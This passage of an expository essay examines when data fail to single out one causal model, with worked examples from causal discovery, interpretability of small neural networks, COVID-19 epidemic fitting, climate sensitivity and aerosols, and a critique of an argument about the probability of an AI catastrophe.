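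For example, suppose Y = 0.6X + noise still holds, but X is either +1 or −1 and the noise is either +0.8 or −0.8, each with equal probability. The variances are still 1 and the correlation is still 0.6. In the reverse equation, X = 0.6Y + noise, the noise has a size of 0.16 when Y is 1.4 or −1.4, and 1.12 when Y is 0.2 or −0.2. The size of the reverse noise therefore depends on Y, the supposed cause, even though the noise and Y are uncorrelated, while the noise in the true direction is the same size whatever X is.

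Shimizu, Hyvärinen and colleagues (2012), in *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA*, turned this asymmetry into LiNGAM, a method for any number of continuous variables. With enough data, it recovers the whole causal graph and the strength of every effect. It assumes that all effects are linear, that the noise terms are independent and not Gaussian, and that no hidden variable affects two of the visible ones.

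The conclusion depends on these assumptions. In the example, a supporter of "Y causes X" can drop the linear equation and propose that Y takes the values 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4 with equal probability, and that X is +1 when Y is 1.4 or −0.2, and −1 otherwise. This model fits the data as well as the true model does, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Most people would still reject it because it is hard to think of a mechanism that would work this way, but that is a judgement about prior odds, which the data have not changed.

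Ni defines identification relative to a class of models, which makes its dependence on assumptions explicit. A causal quantity is identified if every model in the class that matches the observed distribution gives it the same value. Adding models to the class can therefore make an identified quantity unidentified, with no change in the data. Ni also discusses the assumption that all noise terms have equal variance. In a chain, this makes the first cause the variable with the smallest variance, so the direction is identified even with Gaussian noise. But whether the assumption holds depends on the units of measurement. Recording exercise in minutes instead of hours multiplies its variance by 3,600 and can change which variable appears to come first.

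Observers can test some of these assumptions. Shimizu and colleagues describe two checks, which test whether the estimated effects can be ordered without loops and whether the estimated noise terms are independent. Failing either check shows that something is wrong, but passing both does not fully confirm the model, and they hold that only experiments can verify it. They think a model that passes is probably at least roughly right, since only "pathological cases" would pass both checks otherwise. That is reasonable if contrived models like the one above are rare, but passive data can't show how rare they are. Ni also notes that nearly Gaussian noise gives little information about causal direction in a finite sample, so the difference may be too small to detect even when the assumptions are correct.

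Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove that any assumption strong enough to let researchers derive counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones in general is statistically unverifiable. This holds even when researchers know the order in which the variables occur.

### Quantities that data confine to a range

A quantity is partially identified if unlimited data of a given kind would narrow it to a range but not to a single value. The economist Charles Manski developed partial identification as an alternative to choosing an assumption just because it gives a single answer.

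Suppose investigators want to know the rate of a disease but can observe only 70% of a population, and half of the people they observe have it. These cases make up 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 of the population. The overall rate could be anywhere from 0.35, if nobody in the unobserved 30% has the disease, to 0.65, if everyone in that group does. Testing more people from the observable group will make these limits more precise but will not bring them closer together, because the gap between them is the unobserved share of the population, 0.3.

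This method shows how much each assumption narrows the range. If the unobserved group's rate is no lower than the observed group's, the overall rate is between 0.5 and 0.65. If the two groups' rates differ by at most 0.1, the overall rate is between 0.47 and 0.53. A reader who rejects an assumption can use the wider range.

The same reasoning applies to the effects of interventions, because nobody observes how patients would have fared under the treatment they did not get. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a drug would lower survival from 40% if nobody took it to 25% if everyone did. Yet 74% of the patients who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Doctors mostly give the drug to patients with a symptom that only people with natural resistance to the disease develop, and the drug kills everyone without resistance.

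An observer who knows only the passive data can calculate limits on the drug's effect. Of all patients, 29% take the drug, and 21.5% take it and survive. If everyone took it, at least those 21.5% would survive. At most, the 71% who now go without it would survive too, for a total of 92.5%. If nobody took it, between 22.7% and 51.7% would survive. The drug's effect on survival could therefore be anything from −30 to +70 percentage points. The true effect, −15 points, is inside that range, but so are zero and large benefits. Without further assumptions, the range is 100 points wide and includes zero for any treatment that people either get or don't get and any yes-or-no outcome.

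Even this wide range rules out some models, such as any that predicts 95% survival if everyone takes the drug. But the data do not favour a model that predicts 90% over one that predicts 25%, provided both reproduce the passive data.

### When interventions leave many explanations standing

Interventions may not settle which causal model is right, even in neural networks, where researchers can change any internal part and rerun the system as often as they like. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a network does by finding an understandable algorithm in its internal workings. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's usual tests leave only one explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations and check each one.

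Their main example is a network that computes XOR, a logical operation whose output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways:

- They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neuron's activity. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in total.
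- They also started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. The test was an intervention. They ran the network on one input, copied the activity of the chosen neurons into a run on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm implied. A perfect score requires a match for every pair of inputs. They found 159 perfect mappings, and both algorithms had some.

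Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the counts but did not make the explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

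The raw counts probably overstate the disagreement. For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list four formulas with perfect mappings. One is "(A or B) and not (A and B)", and another is "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". Both can use the same two neurons, with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped, so they are nearly two descriptions of one mechanism. Other differences are harder to dismiss. For example, the step "A or B" can be assigned to either of two neurons.

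So many explanations pass the intervention test partly because it checks so little. Two binary inputs allow only 16 pairs of runs, and the score covers one intermediate step at a time, so it does not test the effect of changing two steps together. Interventions, like passive observations, separate rival explanations only when those explanations predict different results, so researchers need to choose interventions for which the predictions differ.

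Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that several explanations fit the same network. A user may not need to choose between explanations that correctly predict what the network will do and how to change it, as long as they agree about every case the user cares about. Physicists, for example, don't have to choose between the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which start from different quantities but yield the same predictions. But if two explanations agree on the tested inputs and differ on new ones, the user needs to know which is right. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in these experiments, so Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, including one that requires an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

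They acknowledge that their networks are toys and that the problem might shrink in large language models, but they think anyone who expects this should demonstrate it. The field has not settled on a standard of proof. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common framework for evaluating claims about how networks work, and cites recent calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims.

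## How models built from separate parts come to match each other

A causal model usually has several parts that someone can replace without changing the rest. A climate model has one part for clouds and another for ocean currents. An epidemic forecast combines an estimate of how fast the infection spreads with an estimate of how many infected people die. Rival models are often equally accurate on past data because of how their parts fit together.

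Models built from separate parts can come to match each other in three ways. First, rivals may share every part that past data tested and differ only in a part that doesn't affect the probability of those data, as the benevolent and fattening theories of the farmer do. Second, errors in two parts of a model may cancel. A shopkeeper who overestimates the number of customers and underestimates what each one spends can still forecast the day's takings correctly. Third, supporters of a failing model may replace the part that failed with the corresponding part of a more successful rival.

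### What data about one part reveal about another

Let s be the part that the data bear on and c the untested part. The data D depend only on s if, for every version of c,

P(D | s, c) = P(D | s)

Bayes' theorem then gives

P(c | s, D) = P(c | s) × P(D | s, c) / P(D | s) = P(c | s)

Someone who already knew s would therefore learn nothing about c from D. Someone unsure about s has to average over its possible versions:

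P(c | D) = Σ P(c | s) × P(s | D)

The data change P(s | D) but not P(c | s), which comes entirely from the prior. Belief about c can change only if c and s were already linked in the prior.

Suppose forecasters do not know whether progress in a powerful new technology, such as AI, will be fast or slow, and give each a probability of 0.5. They think the probability of a catastrophe is 0.3 if progress is fast and 0.1 if it is slow, which makes 0.20 overall. They then see evidence that is nine times as probable under fast progress as under slow. Their probability of fast progress rises to 0.9, and their probability of catastrophe becomes

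0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.28

The forecasters' probability of catastrophe has risen by eight percentage points, from 0.20 to 0.28, although they have learned nothing about what makes fast progress dangerous. Further evidence about speed could add at most two more points, because the probability would be 0.3 if they were certain that progress is fast and 0.1 if they were certain that it is slow. The rise so far corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 in favour of catastrophe over no catastrophe. The largest such ratio that evidence about speed could produce is about 1.7, or less than one bit.

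If the forecasters had thought catastrophe equally probable at either speed (prior independence), their estimate would have stayed at 0.20.

The limits of 0.1 and 0.3 hold only if "fast" and "slow" capture everything about speed that matters for catastrophe. Suppose "fast" covers two equally probable cases, extremely fast progress with a 0.5 probability of catastrophe and moderately fast progress with a 0.1 probability. The average is still 0.3, but evidence that progress is extremely fast could now raise the forecasters' estimate to 0.5. They might also run an experiment on what fast progress does, which could change the figures of 0.3 and 0.1. A part is untested only relative to a particular body of data, and this experiment would add data that test it.

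The same example shows how an untested part can seem to earn support from data that never bore on it. Here are the probabilities of the four combinations:

| Combination | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, catastrophe | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Fast progress, no catastrophe | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Slow progress, catastrophe | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Slow progress, no catastrophe | 0.45 | 0.09 |

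The evidence multiplied the probability of each fast-progress combination by 1.8. As with the farmer's ordinary mornings, both views gained support, but the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

### Unidentified parameters

Statisticians know this result from their work on parameters that the data do not identify. In *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, Poirier (1998) points out that a Bayesian can always analyse a model with such parameters by starting with a proper prior, one whose probabilities add up to 1, but that for some quantities the prior and posterior distributions will be identical.

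The probability of catastrophe in the example is not such a quantity, because it changed, but we can construct one. Let u be a number between 0 and 1 that represents everything other than speed that affects whether a catastrophe happens. Every value of u is equally probable, whatever the speed. A catastrophe follows fast progress if u is below 0.3, and slow progress if u is below 0.1. This reproduces all four starting probabilities in the table. No amount of data about speed will change the distribution of u.

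Statisticians have disagreed about whether this is a problem. Joseph Kadane held in 1975 that identification is a property of the likelihood function, which would mean it does not depend on anyone's prior. According to *How likelihood and identification went Bayesian*, Bayesians at first could not agree on whether identification involved the prior, the likelihood or the posterior. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that a prior can sometimes identify a parameter in the Bayesian sense even when it is unidentified in the frequentist sense, which considers only the data's probabilities. An extreme prior in the speed example would do this. If the forecasters were certain that catastrophe would follow fast progress and never slow progress, measuring the speed would settle the matter for them, but not for anyone who doubted the link.

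San Martín (2018), in *Identifiability of structural characteristics*, calls the role of identification in Bayesian work "still debatable" and criticises the common view, which he traces to Dennis Lindley, that unidentified parameters cause no real difficulty. Lindley's side is right that the posterior can still be calculated, but it is hard to interpret, because a posterior probability of 0.28 looks the same whether it depends mainly on data or mainly on a prior link. Forecasters can avoid this confusion by also reporting the 0.3 and the 0.1.

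### Duhem's problem

So far the prediction has depended on only one part, but most predictions depend on several. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment therefore never tests a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction follows from a group of assumptions, including some about the instruments. If the prediction fails, at least one assumption is wrong, but the failure does not show which.

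Astronomers faced this problem twice in the nineteenth century. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory of gravity and assumed that the list of known planets was incomplete. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and observers found Neptune there in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, but it did not exist. The error was in Newton's theory of gravity, which Einstein replaced in 1915.

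Probability theory partly answers Duhem by showing how a failed prediction can count more against the assumption that was less certain to begin with. Suppose a prediction follows from two independent assumptions, a and b, which have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The prediction cannot fail if both are right, and it has a 0.5 chance of failing if at least one is wrong. If it fails, the probability of a falls only to 0.78, while the probability of b falls to 0.13.

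But someone who started with the two figures reversed would blame a just as strongly. The failure is equally probable whether only a is wrong or only b is wrong, so it does not discriminate between them. The odds that only b is wrong, rather than only a, were 6 to 1 before the experiment and are still 6 to 1 afterwards. To tell which assumption is wrong, investigators need a test that depends on only one of them, or one that the two errors would affect differently.

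A successful prediction is also ambiguous, because both parts may be right, or both may be wrong in ways that cancel out.

### What it costs to adopt a rival's part

When a prediction fails, a model's supporters can often borrow a replacement part from a rival. The table of four combinations shows how much the evidence still counts against the original model. Suppose a sceptic's model combined slow progress with no catastrophe, and a pessimist's combined fast progress with catastrophe. The evidence shifts the odds from 3 to 1 in favour of the sceptic's model (0.45 to 0.15) to 3 to 1 against it (0.09 to 0.27).

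The sceptic now accepts that progress is fast but still expects no catastrophe. This repaired model gives the evidence the same probability as the pessimist's model does, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Its starting probability is the 0.35 that the forecasters gave to fast progress without catastrophe, rather than the original model's 0.45. The odds between the repaired model and the pessimist's are therefore 0.35 to 0.15, or about 2.3 to 1 in the sceptic's favour, both before and after the evidence. These odds are only a little lower than the 3 to 1 the sceptic began with.

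The repair would make the model much less probable for forecasters who had thought that fast progress would almost certainly end badly. Suppose they gave 0.45 to fast progress with catastrophe and only 0.05 to fast progress without it. The repaired model would start at 9 to 1 against and stay there, even though it fits the evidence just as well.

In general, if the sceptic's original model had parts s₁ and c₁ and the rival has s₂ and c₂, the prior odds between the repaired model and the rival are

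P(s₂, c₁) / P(s₂, c₂) = P(c₁ | s₂) / P(c₂ | s₂)

Both models now contain the adopted part s₂, so its probability cancels, and the comparison depends on how plausible each untested part is given s₂. If the parts are independent, adopting s₂ doesn't make the sceptic's c₁ less plausible. But if the sceptic expected no catastrophe because slow progress would leave time to fix problems, fast progress removes that reason, and the sceptic needs another one.

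Howson applied the same accounting to free parameters, where the version that fits had only a share of the original theory's probability. This is harder with informal models, because people seldom write down the probability of a combination before they need it. A sceptic who has just been wrong about speed may misremember how plausible fast progress without catastrophe once seemed. Critics can make the opposite mistake and count the failed forecast of slow progress against the repaired model, which does not include that forecast. The failure does count against the person who made the forecast, and may be a reason to trust their other judgements less.

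Once the sceptic's model also assumes fast progress, further data about the speed of progress will not separate the two models. If both sides of a long dispute keep correcting their models in this way, they will come to share most of the parts that data have tested, and their remaining disagreements will mostly be about untested parts. Those parts may still be testable.

### Deaths and infections in March 2020

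Cancellation works differently, because each part involved affects the data. If an observation depends on the product of two quantities, doubling one and halving the other leaves the observation unchanged. The data then identify the product but not the two quantities separately.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, nobody knew how many people had already caught the virus. Lourenço, Paton and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental principles of epidemic spread*, fitted an epidemic model to the first 15 days of recorded deaths in the United Kingdom, from 5 to 19 March. In their model,

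deaths by day t = N × ρ × θ × z(t − ψ)

Three versions of the model closely reproduced the same deaths. In the model, N is the population size, ρ is the share of the population at risk of severe disease, and z is the share that has caught the virus. The model sets θ, the probability that someone with severe disease dies, at about 0.14. The delay between infection and death, ψ, is about 17 days. In the table, R₀ is the average number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune.

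| Share at risk of severe disease | R₀ | Share of UK population infected by 19 March |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% | 2.25 | 36% |
| About 1% | 2.75 | 40% |
| About 0.1% | 2.25 | 68% |

Deaths are proportional to ρ × z, so a tenfold smaller share at risk requires ten times as many infections 17 days earlier. To produce 140 deaths, for example, 0.15% of the population must already have caught the virus if 1% are at risk, and 1.5% if 0.1% are at risk. An earlier start to the epidemic can produce the extra infections. With an R₀ of 2.25 and an infectious period of 4.5 days, infections grow tenfold in about eight days. In the fitted versions, where other quantities could also shift slightly, transmission began about six days earlier when the share at risk was 0.1%. The two estimates for 19 March differ by much less than a factor of ten because an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect.

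The versions implied very different future death tolls. If 1% of people were at risk, the virus would kill 0.14% of those it infected, or about 94,000 people if everyone in the UK caught it. If 0.1% were at risk, it would kill about 9,400. Lourenço and colleagues also ran the model with as many as 10% at risk, which would mean about 940,000 deaths.

The deaths could not determine the share of people at risk, so the estimate came mostly from the prior. Lourenço and colleagues centred that prior on 1% in some runs and 0.1% in others. They acknowledged that the estimated course of the epidemic depended on this assumption, and their main recommendation was to measure the share of people who had been exposed. They nevertheless wrote in their abstract that the results suggested "significant levels of herd immunity" in the UK and Italy, although this depended on their assumption that very few people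 were vulnerable.

Other data on severe illness have the same limitation. Jit, Jombart and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating number of cases and spread of coronavirus disease (COVID-19)*, fitted an exponential model to critical-care admissions in the UK. Admissions depend on the number of infections multiplied by the share that become severe, so inferring infections from admissions requires an outside estimate of severity.

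Antibody surveys measure one of the two factors directly. *Prevalence of SARS-CoV-2 antibodies in France* explains that most people who catch the virus develop antibodies, so a survey can estimate how many have ever had it if the test is accurate and the sample represents the population. The REACT-2 study tested more than 100,000 adults in England in June and July 2020 and found antibodies in about 6%. *Covid-19 demography in France and South Africa* reports that the few reliable surveys in France put the share infected at about 6% in late 2020. These surveys took place months after March, so unless antibodies had faded quickly, the share infected by 19 March must have been even smaller.

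Even a small survey of this kind can discriminate. Suppose a perfect test finds antibodies in 3 people out of a random sample of 50. This result is more than 300,000 times as likely if 6% of the population has been infected as if 36% has.

Duhem's problem still applies, because the result also depends on the test. To reconcile a true figure of 36% with a survey result of 6%, the test would have to miss five of every six infections. For 68%, it would have to miss more than nine in ten. *Impact of reduction of susceptibility to SARS-CoV-2 on epidemic dynamics* calls antibody testing unreliable and prone to systematic under-counting. It also warns of spectrum bias, which arises when the patients used to check a test differ from the people it will be used on. A test checked on hospital patients may miss more of the mild infections. If a test missed half of all infections, the ratio from the sample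 of 50 would fall from over 300,000 to about 12. But researchers can study the test separately by using it on people with confirmed mild infections, and they would find it hard to overlook errors large enough to reconcile the March estimates with the survey.

### Climate sensitivity and aerosols

Climate scientists have studied a similar cancellation for much longer. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Past warming depends on both sensitivity and forcing, the net change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases, aerosols and other influences. Aerosols are tiny particles, many of them from burning fuel, that cool the planet overall by reflecting sunlight and altering clouds. A model with high sensitivity and strong aerosol cooling can therefore reproduce the same past warming as one with low sensitivity and weak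 aerosol cooling.

Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, compared nine full climate models and two simpler ones. All of them simulated twentieth-century warming reasonably well, although their sensitivities differed by a factor of two to three. Models with higher sensitivity used less total forcing. Total forcing differed by a factor of two between models, and much of that variation came from a threefold range in aerosol forcing.

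A simple energy balance shows how the match arises. If F is total forcing, T is the warming so far, and Q is the heat still flowing into the oceans, then

Q = F − T / S

where S is the eventual warming per unit of forcing. This rearranges to S = T / (F − Q). Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, takes observed warming as 0.7 °C and ocean heat uptake as 0.7 watts per square metre. Suppose that everything except aerosols adds 3.0 watts per square metre, and that doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.7. Three different values for aerosol forcing then give:

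| Aerosol forcing (W/m²) | Total forcing (W/m²) | Sensitivity to doubled CO₂ | Eventual warming if aerosols disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.8 | 1.2 | 5.2 °C | 4.2 °C |
| −1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 °C | 1.9 °C |
| −0.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 °C | 1.2 °C |

Every row reproduces the observed 0.7 °C exactly, but the eventual warming in the last column varies by more than a factor of three.

*Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports that the temperature record constrains low sensitivities better than high ones, and the table also suggests why. Reducing total forcing by 0.1 raises the implied sensitivity by only 0.1 °C in the bottom row but by 1.3 °C in the top row, because F is already close to Q there and dividing by a small difference magnifies any error.

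Knutti found a correlation of about −0.5 between sensitivity and total forcing in the next generation of models, and thought it was unlikely to be chance. Modellers know how much the world has warmed, and this could plausibly have influenced which forcings and cloud schemes they included. Cancellation could also arise without such choices, because the effect of aerosols on clouds and the response of clouds to warming both depend partly on how a model represents clouds and rain. Changing that representation could shift both in compensating directions.

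Critics of climate modelling cited Kiehl's finding. The blog Climate Audit, in *Kiehl (2007) on Tuning GCMs* (2007), quoted the paper at length and suggested that the models may "do little more than embody certain key assumptions". Kiehl himself had called the temperature record a necessary but not sufficient test of a model. Knutti replied that scientists should treat past warming as a constraint that helped to shape the models, much as simpler models use it openly to set their parameters. The observations then constrain combinations of parameters and possibly not each parameter individually, as expected when the data depend on a combination.

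This is a good defence of the models, but Knutti accepts that if past warming helped to shape a model, treating its agreement with past warming as an independent test would be double counting. The agreement could also be partly spurious. Only 7 of the 23 models that Knutti examined included the first of the two main effects of aerosols on clouds. In his simulations with a simpler model, an extra 0.5 watts per square metre of aerosol cooling spoiled the match with observed warming, and restoring the match required raising average sensitivity by at least 2 °C, to 5.2 °C.

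According to Knutti, natural influences alone cannot reproduce the observed pattern of warming across regions and decades, even when researchers scale up their effects. The temperature record therefore distinguishes strongly between human and purely natural causes, but only weakly between many combinations of climate sensitivity and aerosol cooling.

### What has narrowed the range since

Researchers have narrowed the range since 2008. In its sixth assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a "very likely" range of 2.0 to 5.0 °C for equilibrium sensitivity and 1.2 to 2.4 °C for the transient climate response, which is the warming at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. However, *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) notes that the sensitivities of newer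 models are more spread out than those of the previous generation.

Boardman and colleagues used warming since 1975 to choose among these models. Models that warmed more over this period tend to have a higher transient response, so observed warming can indicate which values are realistic. With data up to 2024, they estimate a transient response of 1.81 °C, with a very likely range of 1.28 to 2.33 °C. This counts against the most sensitive models, several of which have a transient response above this range.

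Individual models can still match for different reasons. In the simulations that Boardman and colleagues list, the French model CNRM-CM6-1-HR warmed by 0.84 °C between 1975 and 2024, and the Norwegian model NorESM2-LM warmed by 0.88 °C. Their transient responses differ by 1 °C, at 2.48 and 1.48 °C. The list uses one simulation per model, so natural variability may explain part of the similarity in warming.

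Skeie (2026), in *Observational-based estimates of climate sensitivity*, combines surface temperatures with ocean heat measurements and prior knowledge of forcing. Earlier studies of this kind gave best estimates of equilibrium sensitivity between 1.9 and 2.2 °C, and adding the record temperatures of 2023 and 2024 made little difference. But letting aerosol forcing vary more freely raises the upper end of the range, as the energy-balance formula implies. The method also measures only the feedbacks that have operated so far, so it does not test any that become important later.

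Skeie checked the method on simulations from four climate models, whose true sensitivities are known. Most of the estimates were too low. Simulations of a single model that differed only in natural variability gave estimates up to 4.1 °C apart, so the real world's single history may not be typical.

Satellites provide another kind of evidence by measuring how much more energy the Earth absorbs than it releases. Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity*, compared this imbalance with simulations from 30 models and found that those with sensitivities between 3 and 5 °C matched it best. This range is well above the estimates from surface temperature and ocean heat. The difference may come partly from feedbacks that have not yet appeared. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) describe a similar tension for the transient response. Temperature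 trends have consistently favoured the lower end of the models' range, but recent evidence from the energy imbalance contrasts with this.

The imbalance alone does not remove the trade-off. It equals forcing minus the extra energy that a warmer planet radiates to space, so stronger forcing can still compensate for a larger loss of energy. The trend in the imbalance could help, but researchers disagree about how much of it comes from aerosols. Some evidence suggests that a slight weakening of aerosol cooling over the past 20 years contributed to the rise in the imbalance. But research described in University of Miami's *Earth's growing heat imbalance driven more by clouds than air pollution* (2025) found that aerosol changes in the northern and southern hemispheres largely cancelled out.

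A more direct approach is to study the aerosol part separately. *Remaining aerosol forcing uncertainty after observational constraint* (Regayre, Prévost and colleagues, 2026) compared a large set of simulations with observations, which reduced the uncertainty in some regions but not in others. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a set of tests for climate models, requires each model to simulate the industrial era with only human aerosols changing. A model passes if the aerosols cool the planet and their forcing in 2015 is between −2.0 and −0.5 watts per square metre. This test is meant to catch models that reproduce past warming through compensating errors, but it will catch only the crudest cases, because the permitted range is wider than the range of aerosol forcing in the table above.

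No survey can do here what antibody tests did in 2020, because nobody can observe a world in which only aerosols changed, but future temperatures may help separate the models. Knutti noted that the size of aerosol forcing matters little for projections over the next few decades as long as the ratio of sulphate aerosols to greenhouse gases stays about the same. That ratio may now be changing, because emissions of the gases that form aerosols have fallen over the past decade, according to Skeie, while carbon dioxide has continued to accumulate. As the aerosol cooling that offset high sensitivity shrinks, models that matched through the twentieth century should begin to predict different temperatures.

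## Whether present-day evidence bears on an unprecedented catastrophe

Climate modellers whose models agree about past warming but predict different future temperatures can wait to see which predictions are more accurate. People who disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe may not be able to wait, because the observation that settles the question could be the catastrophe itself. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a post from February 2026, argues that no amount of evidence from before such an event can settle how likely it is.

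The post calls a probability canonical if it stays about the same across reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The probability of a huge asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical in this sense, because routine observations of orbits push everyone towards a similar figure. The argument that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not canonical has four steps:

1. Some accounts of AI imply a high risk of catastrophe and others a low risk, but both kinds predict the history of AI so far.
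2. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore close to 1. The post calls this condition evidential screening.
3. The posterior odds are then almost the same as the prior odds.
4. The prior odds depend on the framework a person starts from, so the person's estimate mostly reflects that framework.

The post's main example is a dispute about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared building AGI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied with a mocking parable in which AGI is an incoming asteroid. The example is an odd choice because Bostrom does not commit to a probability of catastrophe, as a footnote in the post acknowledges. He considers probabilities from 1% to 99%, and his main disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how to decide whether to build AGI.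 They could therefore disagree about building it even if they agreed on the risk.

If both accounts predict the same history, the next two steps follow from Bayes' theorem, but the post never shows that the accounts do. Its formal appendix defines evidential screening as the condition that the likelihood ratios among the leading models all stay within a small bound, and its main theorem assumes this condition. Elsewhere the post treats evidential screening as proof that data cannot overcome people's priors. It claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would not overcome them, which could be true only of high-risk accounts that did not predict a catastrophe in that time.

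### How far two frameworks can disagree

The post represents a framework as a programming language. It relies on Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The method gives a hypothesis a higher prior probability if a shorter program can describe it. Let K_A(H) be the length in bits of the shortest program for hypothesis H in language A. The prior weight of H is 2 to the power of −K_A(H), so each extra bit halves it. Ideas built into a language take fewer bits to express than ideas foreign to it.

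There is a limit to how much two languages can disagree about these lengths. A program written in language B will run in language A if someone adds a translator. If that translator is t_BA bits long, then

K_A(H) ≤ K_B(H) + t_BA

and in the same way K_B(H) ≤ K_A(H) + t_AB. This result is called the invariance theorem.

Now let H be a high-risk model and L a low-risk model. In language A, the log-odds of H over L are K_A(L) − K_A(H) plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the same in both languages, so it cancels when we subtract B's log-odds from A's:

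(K_A(L) − K_B(L)) − (K_A(H) − K_B(H))

Each bracket lies between −t_AB and t_BA, so the two log-odds can differ by at most t_AB + t_BA bits.

This limit is extremely loose, although the post presents it as the reason its argument does not let people believe whatever they like. Suppose catastrophe is certain under H and impossible under L, and one person gives catastrophe a probability of 99% while another gives it 1%. Their odds differ by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801, or about 13.3 bits. Any two translators with a combined length of 14 bits permit this disagreement. That is less than two characters of ordinary text, and real translators would be far longer.

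Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that the theorem is mainly useful in the long run. For any two fixed languages, the lengths they give to an ever-growing sequence, divided by the length of the sequence, converge. But for any particular sequence, the difference between the two lengths can be arbitrarily large, depending on the choice of languages.

The post also needs to show that frameworks do disagree substantially. It considers the objection that a sensible person averages over many models, including moderate ones, so that the overall estimate stays stable. Its answer is that changing frameworks may reverse which whole group of models is simple, a situation it calls complexity inversion. Suppose the high-risk group gives catastrophe a probability of p_H and the low-risk group p_L. After the evidence, framework A favours the high-risk group by d bits, and framework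 B favours the low-risk group by d bits. If no other models matter, the two overall estimates differ by

(p_H − p_L) × (2^d − 1) / (2^d + 1)

With p_H at 60% and p_L at 2%, the estimates are:

| Advantage d, in bits | Estimate under framework A | Estimate under framework B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 21% |
| 3 | 54% | 8% |
| 6 | 59% | 3% |

Six bits are enough to produce almost the whole possible difference of 58 percentage points, so averaging does not protect the estimate if the frameworks lean in opposite directions. But the mathematics does not imply that they do, because long translators allow a large disagreement without requiring one. Translating English into Japanese takes a long dictionary, but a recipe that is short in one language is usually short in the other. The post suggests that misaligned AI might be simple to describe in Yudkowsky's framework and complicated in Bostrom's,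 but it does not measure the complexity in either.

Dependence on language also extends beyond predictions of catastrophe. According to Sterkenburg, many people see the choice of language as a main challenge for Solomonoff's theory in general. This choice affects the asteroid estimate too, until enough discriminating evidence accumulates. The case for treating AI differently therefore depends on the claim that present-day evidence about AI does not discriminate between rival models.

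### A first impact

A commenter on the post challenged that claim with a thought experiment. No meteor has ever hit a certain Earth-sized planet, but its inhabitants can see one the size of the Moon heading towards them. They still know enough physics to predict what will happen. They could use experiments with falling stones and kettles to work out that a body with the Moon's mass travelling at 20 kilometres per second carries about 4,000 times the energy needed to boil away the Earth's oceans.

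The post's author agreed, but replied that AI is different because people dispute the mechanism. The inhabitants have seen gravity act on other objects, but nobody has a comparable understanding of how advanced AI would lead to disaster or to safety. The distinction is reasonable, but it gives up part of the claim in the post's title, because lack of precedent is not the obstacle if observers can test the parts of the mechanism elsewhere. The question is then which parts of an AI catastrophe people can test.

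The commenter also argued that everyday evidence about AI is plentiful, since people on both sides constantly appeal to facts about algorithms, economics and geopolitics. An ideal reasoner with unlimited patience, the commenter said, could surely resolve their dispute. It could even simulate a million civilisations as they built superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The author answered that plentiful data may still not discriminate between rival models, and that computing power cannot supply missing data. Even an ideal reasoner would have to consider every possible world that would have produced the same history.

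The post is right about quantity, but its point about possible worlds would also count against the asteroid estimate. Some of those worlds have a law of gravity that fails next week, and they fit all past observations as well as ordinary gravity does. The post still counts the estimate as canonical, presumably because such worlds are too contrived to deserve much weight. Rival models that match the data therefore make an estimate depend on someone's framework only if they are also plausible.

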